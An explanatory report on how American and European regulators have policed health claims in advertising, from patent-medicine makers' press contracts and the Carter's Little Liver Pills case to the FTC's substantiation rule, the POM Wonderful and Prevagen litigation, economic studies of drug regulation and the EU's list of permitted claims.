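F. J. Cheney's red clause voided an advertising contract if a hostile law passed. A Collier's article of November 1905, reprinted with Adams's series, showed the contracts of three other makers, J. C. Ayer, C. I. Hood and Munyon, which let the company cancel if the state or Congress passed a harmful law. In identical wording, all three also let the company cancel if anything detrimental to its interests appeared "in the reading columns or elsewhere in the paper", which included the advertising columns. A wealthy St. Louis businessman tried to pay for a magazine exposé of patent medicines to run as an advertisement in every newspaper in the country, but only a few small papers in Texas ran it.

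The makers were mainly trying to stop state laws that would have forced them to list their ingredients. In February 1905 Cheney wrote to Massachusetts publishers that he would have to stop advertising in the state if five bills then before the legislature became law, and he referred them to their contracts. On March 15 the lower house debated a bill to put the contents on every bottle for a whole afternoon. About twenty members spoke, and one passed round a bottle of Peruna for the others to taste. The bill failed, and Collier's reported that the Springfield Republican was the only newspaper in the state to cover the debate.

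Manufacturers could punish a newspaper for articles they disliked by canceling their advertising. After the Cleveland Press ran articles about a "drug trust", the trade's organizer in the city asked fifteen manufacturers to use their influence. Six canceled their advertising by telegram within forty-eight hours, and the paper lost over $18,000. The head of the newspaper group that owned it then sent word that his papers would carry no more such articles.

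Cheney defended his clause in a letter to William Allen White, the editor of the Emporia Gazette in Kansas. He wrote that he signed three-year advertising contracts, and if a state outlawed his product he would be paying to advertise something he could not sell there. He also pointed out that North Dakota had passed a labeling law even though every paper carrying his advertising there had signed the clause. Protecting himself from that expense is a sensible reason for the clause, but he had described it differently to his fellow manufacturers. He had told them that it would "shift the responsibility" for fighting bills from the makers to the newspapers, and that it had already worked in Illinois. His explanation to White also cannot account for the other makers' second clause, because a critical article does not make a product illegal to sell.

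The tactic failed in North Dakota, and the manufacturers voted to withdraw their advertising from the state. Collier's thought it failed because most of the state's papers were small weeklies whose sole owners decided what to print, while on a city paper the business office could overrule the editor. The newspaper contracts also did not cover national magazines. Janssen credits Collier's and the Ladies' Home Journal, among others, with rousing the public before Congress passed the 1906 Act, although he thinks women's clubs did more than anyone to win the vote.

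### Sixteen years over one word

Even after 1938, an advertiser faced no penalty for ignoring an FTC order until the order became final, and before then it could contest the charge in hearings and then appeal.

Carter Products sold Carter's Little Liver Pills, a laxative made from two plant drugs, aloes and podophyllum. In newspaper and radio advertisements, the company promised that the pills would "wake up the flow" of bile from the liver, relieve dozens of vague ailments, and even let people overeat and overindulge without the usual discomfort the next day. On May 28, 1943, the FTC issued a complaint challenging each of these claims and the word "Liver" in the name.

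The Commission ordered Carter to stop, but the Ninth Circuit set the order aside because the hearing examiner had cut short the company's questioning of three of the Commission's medical experts (Judge Bone, *Carter Products, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, 1959). The Supreme Court then allowed the Commission to reopen the case and take more evidence. By that time one of the experts, Dr. Lockwood, had died. Carter could not question him again, so the examiner struck out his testimony and the exhibits that depended on it. The other two experts returned for long cross-examinations. In 1955 Carter asked the Commission to remove the examiner for bias and drop the case, and the Commission refused. It issued a second order in October 1956, after about 149 hearings in all, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 1959.

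TIME's *Medicine*, a short news item about the ruling, put the cost to taxpayers at more than a million dollars. The first order alone came after 142 hearings in six cities, with 11,000 pages of testimony. Carter announced another appeal, but the Supreme Court declined to hear it, and the product became Carter's Little Pills.

The factual dispute was small. The Commission's lawyers argued that it came down to whether the pills had any effect on the production and flow of bile, and Bone found strong support for this in the record. The burden was on the Commission to show that the pills had no such effect, using experts whom the company could question at length. Carter could keep selling the pills under the old name while the argument went on. Some of the delay was the Commission's own fault, because the first hearing had been unfair. An honest seller would also want the right to cross-examine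 the experts against him.

TIME's *Advertising* ranks Carter's case as the FTC's longest such effort and puts Geritol, an iron tonic, second. The FTC began investigating Geritol in 1959 and argued that it would not help most people with vague, listless feelings. In 1967 it ordered the maker to drop the claims. In 1969 a television announcer was still telling viewers that Geritol "builds iron power in your blood fast".

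### Rewording the claim

The 1962 requirement of proof applied to drugs, but whether a product counts as a drug depends largely on what the seller says it is for, so sellers could change which rules applied by changing their claims. Congress made this much easier with the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, which followed a large letter-writing campaign by supplement makers and their customers. The Act allows makers of products such as vitamins, minerals and herbs to use a *structure/function claim*, a statement that a supplement supports a normal function or part of the body, without asking the FDA first.

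The maker must have evidence that the claim is truthful and not misleading, and must notify the FDA within 30 days after it starts selling the product with that claim. The label must also state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease.

A supplement's maker may not claim that it treats or prevents a disease, but permitted and forbidden claims can be very similar. Under rules the FDA issued in 2000, a label may say that a supplement helps maintain cholesterol levels that are already normal, but not that it lowers cholesterol. "Supports the immune system" is acceptable, while "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" is a disease claim.

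If it was made of herbs, the arthritis tonic that could not go on sale in 1963 as an untested new drug could now be sold as a supplement that "helps support joint function". Shoppers with arthritis would have little doubt what it was for. The makers' best argument is that hardly anyone would pay for large trials of a common herb that any competitor could then sell, so a drug-style rule would have taken many harmless products off the shelves. Unlike the old guaranty phrase, the disclaimer at least tells buyers plainly that the government has not checked the claim.

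Supplement makers still had to have evidence for their claims, and the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked whether they did in *Dietary Supplements: Structure/Function Claims Fail To Meet Federal Requirements* (2012). Investigators chose 127 supplements sold for weight loss or immune support, examined the labels and asked the makers for their evidence. Overall, the documents fell short of the FDA's guidance on competent and reliable scientific evidence. Twenty percent of the supplements, about 25 products, had a prohibited disease claim on the label, and seven percent lacked the required disclaimer. The FDA also could not readily tell whether companies had sent in the notices they legally had to send.

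The inspector general's staff deliberately picked these products from two popular categories, so the percentages do not describe the whole market. The guidance on evidence was also only advisory, so a company that departed from it was not automatically breaking the law. More seriously, the FDA had no explicit power to demand the evidence. The inspector general recommended that it ask Congress for that power, and the FDA replied that it would consider doing so. A maker with weak evidence, or none, therefore ran little risk if it worded its claims carefully.

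### What the tactics have in common

Nearly all of these sellers moved their message to a place, wording or speaker that the rule did not cover. Pinkham could keep advertising in newspapers and magazines when officials could only police its labels. Johnson printed a true statement about compliance that buyers would probably misread, and a modern supplement maker writes "supports" where it once would have written "cures". Paine's Celery Compound had politicians praise it, and Cheney got newspapers to argue against new laws in their own editorials. Carter instead kept its claims as they were and fought to stop the order from taking effect.

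The 1962 requirement was harder to get round because it applied to the product as well as to the words used to sell it. But the 1994 Act let makers avoid it if their product could pass as a supplement, so they no longer had to show anyone their evidence before making a sale.

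## What counts as enough proof for a health claim today?

The FTC regulates advertising for supplements, foods and non-prescription medicines. Since the 1970s, it has treated making a factual claim without adequate support as illegal in itself. To apply this rule, the FTC determines how a buyer would understand the advertisement, whether that meaning is a factual claim, and what evidence the seller had when the advertisement ran.

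### What would a buyer take from the advertisement?

The FTC judges an advertisement by its *net impression*, meaning what reasonable buyers would take from the whole of it, including the pictures and anything it implies. When the FTC (2017) sued the maker of Prevagen, a supplement sold to improve memory, it transcribed one of the product's television commercials. An announcer asked whether a protein from jellyfish could improve your memory, and an actor in a white coat appeared beside the words "Our Scientists Say 'Yes!'" A bar chart then filled the screen and showed memory improving over 90 days. A small box briefly showed the standard FDA disclaimer for supplements. Most viewers would conclude that scientists had tested the product and found that it worked, and the disclaimer would do little to change that impression.

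Fine print gives a seller little protection. Jones Day's *The FTC Overhauls and Expands 25-Year-Old Health Products Advertising Compliance Guide* (2023) explains that, under the FTC's current guidance, a disclosure is inadequate if the advertisement still misleads a significant minority of consumers. Sellers are also responsible for what they imply. King & Spalding's *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore* gives the FTC's example of a nasal strip advertised for snoring. Because snoring is the main symptom of sleep apnea, a breathing disorder, the FTC would expect the seller to have evidence that the strips treat apnea or to make clear that they don't.

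The "I'm well because of Liquozone" advertisements of 1905 would be an easy case under this test. But in its policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC (1984) promised to challenge only reasonable interpretations of an ad, so a seller does not have to have proof for every odd reading.

### Is it a claim of fact?

Only objective claims need evidence. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) describes these as generally about something measurable or otherwise verifiable. *Puffery*, which is vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes as fact, such as "the finest tonic money can buy", needs no proof.

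Prevagen's marketing made both testable and untestable claims. Its maker's president called the jellyfish ingredient "a gift from the sea", which nobody could test. "Improves memory within 90 days" has a measurable outcome and a deadline. "A sharper mind" and "clearer thinking" are harder to classify because they sound like ordinary sales talk. They might pass as puffery in another setting, but the commercial used them right after a chart and the words "clinically shown", and the government challenged them as claims of cognitive benefit.

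### What evidence did the seller have?

The rule on evidence comes from a 1972 FTC decision about a Pfizer sunburn product. Pfizer had advertised that the product would anesthetize nerves in sensitive sunburned skin, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The FTC decided that a company must have a *reasonable basis* for such a claim before making it. It dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, emphasizes that an advertiser without this basis breaks the law even if the product works as advertised.

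A seller can be liable for a true claim if he had no grounds for it. The FTC explained in 1984 that anyone who states a fact about a product implies that he has grounds for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew he had none. A seller who guesses correctly has still misled people about what he knew. The *Pfizer* rule makes a maker liable for claims about a medicine he never tested, even though he had been safer not testing it under the Sherley Amendment of 1912.

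How much evidence a seller needs depends on six factors. The table applies them to two invented claims.

| Factor | "This soap lathers in cold water" | "This tablet lowers your risk of a heart attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Buyers can check it at the sink | Buyers cannot check it |
| Type of product | Soap | Something people swallow every day |
| Harm if the claim is false | The price of the soap | Someone may go without a treatment that works |
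| Benefit if it is true | Small | Very large |
| Cost of proof | A few dollars | Possibly millions of dollars |
| What experts expect | A simple washing test | A randomized trial |

These factors can conflict. The possible harm from the heart tablet is a reason to demand strong proof, but if the tablet works, requiring expensive proof could keep people from hearing about it. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* uses this point to defend health claims in cereal advertising, arguing that buyers had little to lose if the claims were wrong and a great deal to gain if they were right. That argument is fair for breakfast cereal, which people were going to eat anyway, but weaker for a pill that someone might take instead of seeing a doctor.

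The FTC asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. Its 1998 guide for supplement makers defined this broadly as tests, research, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field.

A company must have evidence for a health claim before making it. Under the 1984 statement, the FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether a case is worth bringing, whether the seller's earlier evidence was as weak as it seemed, and how broad an order should be. But a company that had no evidence when it made a claim can't escape liability by running a study afterward. The FTC also decided in 1984 to ask companies for their evidence individually and usually in private. It had previously made public demands of whole industries, and concluded that these cost a lot and achieved little more than individual requests.

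The FTC still carries the burden of proof in court, but it now has an easier case to prove. In its case against Carter's Little Liver Pills, it had to show that the pills had no effect on bile. Under the substantiation rule, it has to show only that the seller's evidence was inadequate. The rule applies to objective claims about any product, and the FTC has used it against sellers of AI tools as well as sellers of pills.

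### Claims that proof exists

A seller who says "tests prove" or "doctors recommend" makes two claims, one about the product and one about the evidence. Lawyers call the second an *establishment claim*. The FTC requires the seller to have at least the level of support that the advertisement describes or implies, and the six factors cannot reduce that requirement. If a company's advertisement refers to two clinical trials, the company must have two, even if one would have been a reasonable basis for the product claim alone.

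The FTC's Prevagen complaint had separate counts for claims that the product works and claims that trials showed it works. It alleged that "Prevagen improves memory" was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It alleged only that "Prevagen is clinically shown to improve memory" was false, because that claim is about what a trial showed. Such a claim can be false even if the product works. A company that says its product passed a safety test is also making a claim about a test result.

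### The free-speech limit

The First Amendment protects truthful advertising, so American regulators cannot ban a health claim just because the science is unsettled. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* test, the government may ban misleading advertising. To restrict other advertising, it needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary.

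*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) applied this test to supplement labels. Companies need the FDA's permission to say that a food or supplement reduces the risk of a disease, and the FDA gave it only where there was "significant scientific agreement". Two supplement marketers, Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, wanted to use four claims, including that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. The FDA refused, arguing that a claim without such agreement was bound to mislead, and it would not consider adding a disclaimer.

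The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the FDA, holding that the agency had to consider whether a disclaimer, such as one saying the evidence was inconclusive, would prevent deception. The FDA could still reject a claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or if the agency could show that a disclaimer would only confuse people.

The FDA then began to allow *qualified health claims*, in which the label describes how weak the evidence is. Under wording the agency offered in 2005, green tea sellers could mention breast cancer only if they added that the tea was highly unlikely to reduce the risk of it. Sellers are unlikely to want to print that, which suggests that honest disclosure can have much the same effect as a ban. Companies use vaguer words when they can, but McDermott's *FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance* notes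 that under the FTC's guidance, qualifiers such as "may", "helps" and "promising" are probably inadequate, because buyers cannot tell from them how good the evidence is.

### POM Wonderful and the two-trial rule

From 2003 to 2010, POM Wonderful, which sold pomegranate juice and supplements, ran advertisements citing medical studies that supposedly showed its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. *Pom squad at the DC Circuit* (Tushnet, 2015) quotes the court's finding that many of these advertisements mischaracterized the evidence.

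Unlike Liquozone's makers, POM had paid for real research, but the better studies did not support its claims. For heart disease, researchers followed 19 patients and reported that arterial plaque fell by up to 30 percent in those who drank the juice. A later trial compared juice with a placebo in 289 people for 18 months and found no significant difference by the end, but POM kept advertising the 30 percent figure. Its prostate study followed fewer than fifty men already treated for prostate cancer. A blood marker of the disease rose more slowly after they began drinking the juice, but all of them drank it, so nobody could tell whether its rise would have slowed anyway. In the erectile dysfunction study, 53 men tried both juice and placebo, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

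The FTC ordered POM to stop making claims about treating or preventing any disease without at least two randomized, controlled human trials showing statistically significant results. In a *randomized* trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so the groups should differ only in what they were given. According to Arnold & Porter's *POM Wonderful* (2015), POM argued that its evidence was good enough and that the FTC's standard was practically impossible to meet and violated the First Amendment.

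In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the FTC's order against POM because the company's advertisements were deceptive and the First Amendment does not protect deceptive advertising. The court also let the FTC require one randomized trial for future disease claims. That requirement addresses a weakness in POM's evidence, since its prostate study had no comparison group.

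The court rejected the requirement for a second trial because the FTC had not explained why every disease claim about every POM product should need two. One large, well-run trial with a clear result can be better evidence than two small ones, but under the order POM could not have based a disease claim on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit's POM Wonderful Decision* (2015) quotes the court's worry that consumers "may be denied useful, truthful information about products" that could treat or prevent serious disease. The court left open whether the FTC could require two trials in some cases, but held that it needed a better reason than it had given.

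### The 2022 guidance

In December 2022 the FTC replaced its 1998 guide for supplement makers with one that covers all health-related claims, according to Covington's *FTC Issues New Guidance on Health-Related Claims* (2023). The FTC now generally expects randomized controlled trials in humans. Consistent with the *POM* ruling, it does not require a particular number of trials, and it cares more about the quality of the research than the quantity. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues New Guidance Regarding Health Products* adds that results should be both statistically significant and clinically meaningful, since a very large trial can detect a benefit too small for a patient to notice, such as remembering one more word from a list of a hundred.

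Industry lawyers disagree about how far this changed the law. *Misguided*, by Kelley Drye, a law firm that represents Prevagen's maker, argues that the FTC abandoned the "flexible" standard of 1998 and is trying to redefine the law through guidance. The firm has a point, since guidance does not bind the courts. Venable's 2026 checklist for advertisers still calls the standard flexible and does not assume that every claim needs a clinical study of the product. In practice, a company that relies on anything less than a randomized trial has to persuade a judge or jury that experts would accept it.

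### Prevagen

Quincy Bioscience, the maker of Prevagen, ran a randomized trial called the Madison Memory Study between 2009 and 2011. It gave 218 adults with memory concerns either Prevagen or a placebo for 90 days and tested them on nine computerized tasks. The Prevagen group did not improve significantly more than the placebo group on any task.

The researchers then divided the participants into smaller groups and compared the results again, more than 30 times according to the FTC's complaint. Most of these comparisons also showed no statistically significant difference, but a few did, and Quincy based its advertising on those.

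The trouble with this method is a matter of arithmetic. By convention, researchers call a result significant if a product with no effect would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. If someone makes n independent comparisons of a useless product, the chance of at least one false positive is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a pill does nothing, a single comparison has a 5 percent chance of producing a false positive. Thirty independent comparisons have about a 79 percent chance of producing at least one, and the expected number is 1.5. Prevagen's comparisons overlapped, so the 79 percent figure is only a rough guide, but a useless pill might produce a few good results in more than 30 comparisons. Statisticians correct for this by setting a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons, and Quincy, Prevagen's maker, had not done so. The FTC's *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee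 Federal Trade Commission* (2025) recounts that Janet Wittes, a biostatistician who testified for the government, compared the method to picking the winner of a horse race after the race was over.

In its appeal brief, Quincy Bioscience (2025) argues that it was right to focus on the participants who matched Prevagen's target customers. It says that 100 of the 218 participants scored between 0 and 2 on a screening questionnaire, which indicates normal aging or very mild impairment, and it reports significant improvements on several tasks within this group. It adds that the study's protocol had planned for a sample of 100.

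This would be a good defense if the researchers had chosen that group before seeing any results. Wittes testified that all the available evidence suggested they had not. A plan to enroll 100 people is not by itself a plan to analyze the 100 with the lowest scores. Quincy could have settled the question by running a second trial with only those people. *Prevagen*, a 2017 article from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, noted that the company had not reported testing the product again.

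The advertising also made the trial's results look better than they were. The chart on labels and in commercials showed steep improvement on a recall task, although the difference from placebo was not significant. It left out day 60, when people taking Prevagen did slightly worse than those on placebo. In 2020 Quincy added a note that its claims were based on a study of "subgroups of individuals who were cognitively normal or mildly impaired". The note was accurate, but few shoppers would guess from the word "subgroups" that the trial as a whole had failed.

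The FTC and New York's attorney general sued in January 2017. The trial judge dismissed the case that September because, according to CSPI, the government had shown only an increased risk that the claims were wrong. The Second Circuit appeals court revived it in 2019. In March 2024 a jury considered eight statements under New York law and found that competent and reliable scientific evidence supported none of them.

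The jury also found that only two of the eight statements were *materially* misleading, meaning likely to affect a reasonable consumer's decision to buy or use the product. These were that Prevagen reduces memory problems associated with aging, and that it is clinically shown to do so. It is hard to see why a shopper would care about that promise and not about "improves memory". But deception under federal law requires materiality, so the judge held Quincy liable under the FTC Act for those two statements only.

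The judge nevertheless banned all eight statements, and any similar ones, nationwide. In the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2024), he relied on *fencing-in*, a doctrine that lets a court prohibit related conduct to prevent future violations, and noted that Quincy had kept using the statements after the trial. Quincy calls this punishment without liability. The FTC replies that none of the eight had adequate support, and that a narrower ban would let the company make the same promise in other words. The FTC's concern is realistic, given how patent medicine sellers responded to earlier rules.

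Both courts refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. The Second Circuit heard arguments on February 26, 2026. According to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026), the judges questioned whether the jury had "acquitted" Quincy on the six other statements. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### What happens to a seller who loses

The usual remedy is an order to stop making the claim. The FTC can issue one after its own administrative proceedings, or ask a federal court for an injunction, as it did with Prevagen. A first offense often costs a company much less than violating a final FTC order, which carries civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

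Ordering a company to stop making a false claim does not change what people already believe. Warner-Lambert had advertised since 1921 that Listerine mouthwash helped against colds. In 1975 the FTC ordered it to spend about $10 million, roughly a year's advertising budget, on advertisements stating that "Listerine will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". The D.C. Circuit upheld this *corrective advertising* in 1977 but struck out the opening words "Contrary to prior advertising", reasoning that the rest was enough to correct the false belief and that those words would only humiliate the company. The FTC has rarely ordered corrective advertising since.

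It has become harder for the FTC to get refunds for customers. For decades it asked federal courts to order them under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows permanent injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans, the Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize this. The FTC can still seek refunds for deceptive advertising, but more slowly, because it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This brings back something like the 1912 question about the seller's honesty, but only when the FTC seeks money, and the test is now objective.

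The *AMG* decision ended the FTC's claim for refunds from Quincy in September 2021, according to *Prevagen*, a timeline by the group Truth in Advertising (TINA.org). New York could still seek penalties and the company's profits under state law, but the judge refused to award them, citing the jury's mixed verdict and evidence that Quincy had "intended no harm". New York has appealed. Quincy settled a separate class action by customers in 2020, but so far it has paid no penalties or refunds in the government's case. The nationwide ban came twelve years after Quincy put "Improves Memory" on its labels in 2012.

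## Did the proof rules work, and what did they cost?

Prevagen's maker advertised memory benefits for many years before a court stopped it, so a rule that demands proof can still let weak claims through. It can also keep a useful drug off the market or stop a seller from making a true claim they cannot yet prove. Economists have studied both kinds of failure since the 1970s and have found the second much easier to measure.

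### New drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the rules' effects in 1973, a decade after Congress required makers to prove that new drugs worked. By then companies were introducing far fewer *new chemical entities*, meaning drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas give the US numbers in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

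| Period | New chemical entities | Their share of prescription drug sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

Peltzman used figures from 1948 to 1962 to work out how the supply of new drugs followed measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year, or roughly two dollars per American, in preventable sickness and death.

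It is hard to tell how much of the decline the 1962 law caused, because other things changed around the same time. Grabowski and colleagues note that chemists may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, that thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law, and that better toxicity tests cost more. In one version of their model, the number of new drugs per research dollar was already falling by about 10 percent a year between 1954 and 1960, before the law passed.

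The FDA instead replied that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the rate of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues answer that experts have no agreed list of important drugs and that most academic lists show a decline. Peltzman had also checked ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. The law had apparently not kept out many useless drugs. But the Drug Efficacy Study, which reviewed older drugs for the FDA, found in 1969 that the evidence for many of them was poor. Without good trials, experts could easily have rated a useless drug as effective.

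Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate the law from the other causes by using Britain as a comparison. British companies faced the same science and the same fear after thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. Their basic equation was

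log(N/E) = a₀ + a₁D + time trend

where N is the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year, E is their research spending about five years earlier, and D is 0 before 1962 and 1 from then on. For the years after 1960 they set the time trend equal to Britain's decline, about 15 percent a year. They estimated a₁ at −0.85. Productivity therefore fell to e^−0.85, or 43 percent, of what it would otherwise have been, and the cost of each new drug rose 2.3 times. Other versions of the model gave increases as low as 1.8 times.

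This is better evidence than Peltzman's, but Britain is an imperfect comparison. The British figures cover only two years before 1962. Britain also began reviewing drug safety in 1963, and British companies developed drugs for the American market, so the American law may have slowed them down too. Both of these effects would make the estimate too low. On the other hand, the variable D would pick up anything else that changed only in the United States around 1962. The law probably did make new drugs considerably more expensive to develop. How much health patients lost as a result is less certain, partly because a drug that comes with a controlled trial is worth more to them than one without.

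*Peltzman Revisited* returns to the question with newer evidence and finds that approving vaccines faster in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. But the makers of the first Covid vaccines authorized in the United States still ran large randomized trials before authorization. The finding is a good argument for reviewing evidence quickly, but not for dropping the requirement for it.

### Whether FTC enforcement made advertising more honest

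The effect of punishing false claims after the fact is harder to measure, because nobody can count the false advertisements that companies decided not to run. In a 1981 study of FTC cases, Peltzman looked at share prices instead. If a company's shares fall when the FTC accuses it of deception, investors expect the accusation to cost it money, and other advertisers have a reason to be careful.

Higgins and McChesney, in *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, call the effects on share values in this research powerful. But they point out that shares do not fall when the FTC announces an investigation and a settlement at the same time. They explain this partly by noting that many of the claims the FTC challenges do not matter to buyers. A company loses little by dropping such a claim, and the public gains little when it does. A fall in share price is also weak evidence that a company was dishonest,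 because investors would sell shares in a company the FTC had wrongly accused.

Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, studied the period after the FTC began requiring a reasonable basis for advertising claims in the early 1970s. If buyers trust advertisements more, advertising should become more useful to sellers, especially new companies without a reputation. Sauer and Leffler examined how heavily companies advertised, which media they chose, the wealth of the media and the progress of new entrants, and concluded that the requirement had made advertising more credible.

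These are all indirect measures. The FTC also stepped up enforcement when it changed the legal standard, so their effects are hard to separate. More seriously, credible advertising is not necessarily true. The phrase "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act" probably made buyers more confident in patent medicines without making the medicines any better.

### Kellogg's fiber claim

In October 1984 Kellogg began a campaign for All-Bran cereal that cited the National Cancer Institute on the link between fiber and lower cancer risk. Under its policy at the time, the FDA could regulate a food as a drug if its label made a health claim, which in practice banned such claims. The FDA chose not to prosecute, and other cereal makers soon made health claims too.

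FTC economists Ippolito and Mathios (1989) used this as a natural experiment in *Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling*. They compared cereal sales by brand from 1978 to 1987, and used government surveys from spring 1985 and spring 1986 of what women aged 19 to 50 ate.

From 1978 to 1984, government and the press were the public's main sources on fiber and cancer, and buyers did not move toward high-fiber cereals. After cereal advertising on the subject began, the average fiber content of the cereal people bought rose 7 percent, from 1.64 to 1.75 grams an ounce, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Ippolito and Mathios estimated that about 2 million more households ate high-fiber cereal as a result. New cereals also contained more fiber.

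The largest changes were among women who had eaten the least fiber. The share of smokers eating cereals with more than 2 grams of fiber an ounce rose from 3.2 to 5.4 percent, while the share of nonsmokers stayed at about 7 percent. Among nonwhite women it rose from under 1 percent to 4.4 percent. There was no significant shift to cereals with more salt or fat, which critics of health claims had worried about. By 1988, 21 of the 23 cereals that did not state their fiber content had no significant fiber, so shoppers could reasonably treat a missing figure as a bad sign, and makers had good reason to print theirs.

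The study has no comparison group because the change affected the whole country at once. President Reagan's colon cancer diagnosis in 1985 also put the disease in the news, although the researchers thought its effect was too brief to explain the results. The average gain of 0.11 grams of fiber an ounce was tiny next to the 20 to 30 grams a day that the National Cancer Institute recommended. The researchers also warned that Kellogg's claim might be unusual, because a company openly defying a ban would choose a well-documented claim and could cite an official institute.

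The benefit also depends on the claim being true, and Kellogg's advertising would have persuaded people just as well if the claim had been false. Two randomized trials in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2000 found that people who ate more fiber were no less likely to have precancerous polyps return. Observational studies have continued to link fiber to a lower risk of colon cancer, so the question remains open.

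### Europe's list of permitted claims

The European Union chose the strictest approach. Under a regulation adopted in 2006, a seller may make a health claim about a food only if the claim is on an official list, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) must assess the evidence before a claim is listed. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006 on nutrition and health claims* (2020), member states submitted about 44,000 claims in 2008, which the Commission consolidated into 4,637.

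By 2011, EFSA had assessed 2,758 of these. About one in five got a favorable opinion, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *European Health Claims List Promised by the End of 2011*. EFSA's *Health claims* reports just over 260 approved claims as of 2023. The EU has authorized only six of the 47 fiber claims submitted, according to DairyReporter's *How functional food claims are regulated* (2025).

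Sellers still make many claims. A 2013 survey in five countries found a nutrition or health claim on 26 percent of 2,034 foods and drinks, and a health claim on 11 percent. The Commission's analysis of new products found that the share with claims fell slightly before the list took effect in 2012 and has changed little since. The regulation seems to have had more effect on which claims sellers make than on how often they make them. Nobody counted the false claims before and after, so it is hard to say how much more accurate the labels became.

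In September 2010 the Commission suspended assessments of claims about plant products, such as herbal extracts. EFSA had wanted studies in humans and did not accept traditional use as sufficient evidence. It had assessed 530 plant claims and approved none. Food companies and some governments objected, partly because EU law allows herbal medicines to be registered on the basis of traditional use.

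The suspended claims, including the 530 that EFSA had rejected, stayed legal. Sellers may use them on their own responsibility if they follow the regulation's general rules and national law. The Commission counted 2,078 in 2020, and NutraIngredients' *European supplement regulations to watch in 2026* (2026) gives the number as 2,087. EU auditors have asked the Commission to resolve the problem by 2027. An EU report quoted by Vitafoods Insights warns that consumers may wrongly assume somebody has checked these claims.

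The EU restricts new health claims about plants more than old ones. Novel Nutriology, a German company, advertised a "mood-enhancing" saffron extract and said that 77 percent of 50 people in a study had felt better. The participants knew what they were taking, and the advertisement mentioned no comparison group. A trade association sued, and the case reached the EU's highest court (*Novel Nutriology GmbH v Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV*, 2025). King & Spalding's *European Court of Justice restricts advertising for food with botanicals* explains that, under the ruling, sellers may use only the suspended claims that governments submitted in 2008. EFSA is not assessing plant claims, so the law firm sees no way to get a new one approved. A company with an excellent new trial of a herb would be unable to advertise the result, while its competitor could repeat an old claim that nobody has tested.

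### Do people understand disclaimers?

A disclaimer lets a seller make a claim as long as he says how weak the evidence is, but it can avoid this choice only if buyers understand it. In *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims* (2005), Brenda Derby and Alan Levy of the FDA tested several formats in an experiment. Disclaimers in words alone communicated the strength of the evidence poorly, and letter grades, like those on a school report card, did better.

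People in an experiment like this look at a label because a researcher has asked them to, but in a store they may not read the disclaimer at all. A review cited in the Commission's evaluation found that health claims substantially affected people's food choices, but mostly in artificial settings such as surveys, with smaller effects in real supermarkets. Other research it cites found that people judged a claim partly by whether they already knew the ingredient, and could read more into the words than was there. A disclaimer that the evidence is weak may not put off someone who already believes green tea is good for her.

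### Comparing the two kinds of error

It is difficult to say whether a strict rule does more good than harm without knowing how many of the rejected claims are true. If one in five of EFSA's 2,758 assessments was favorable, EFSA turned down about 2,200 claims. Some of these may be true, since a lack of evidence does not make a claim false. If one in ten is true, the regulation suppressed about 220 true claims and stopped about 1,980 false ones. If half are true, it suppressed about 1,100 true claims and stopped about as many false ones. To find out which is closer, somebody would have to run the trials that the sellers did not run.

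Counting claims is also not enough, because some matter far more than others. Losing one effective heart drug could do more harm than a thousand exaggerated claims about yogurt. Nobody knows who died because a company abandoned a drug that was too expensive to test, or who would have bought a useless remedy if the law had allowed it. Peltzman estimated the losses from missing drugs using the gap between a forecast and the actual number of new drugs, and the savings from avoided remedies using expert ratings that may have been unreliable.

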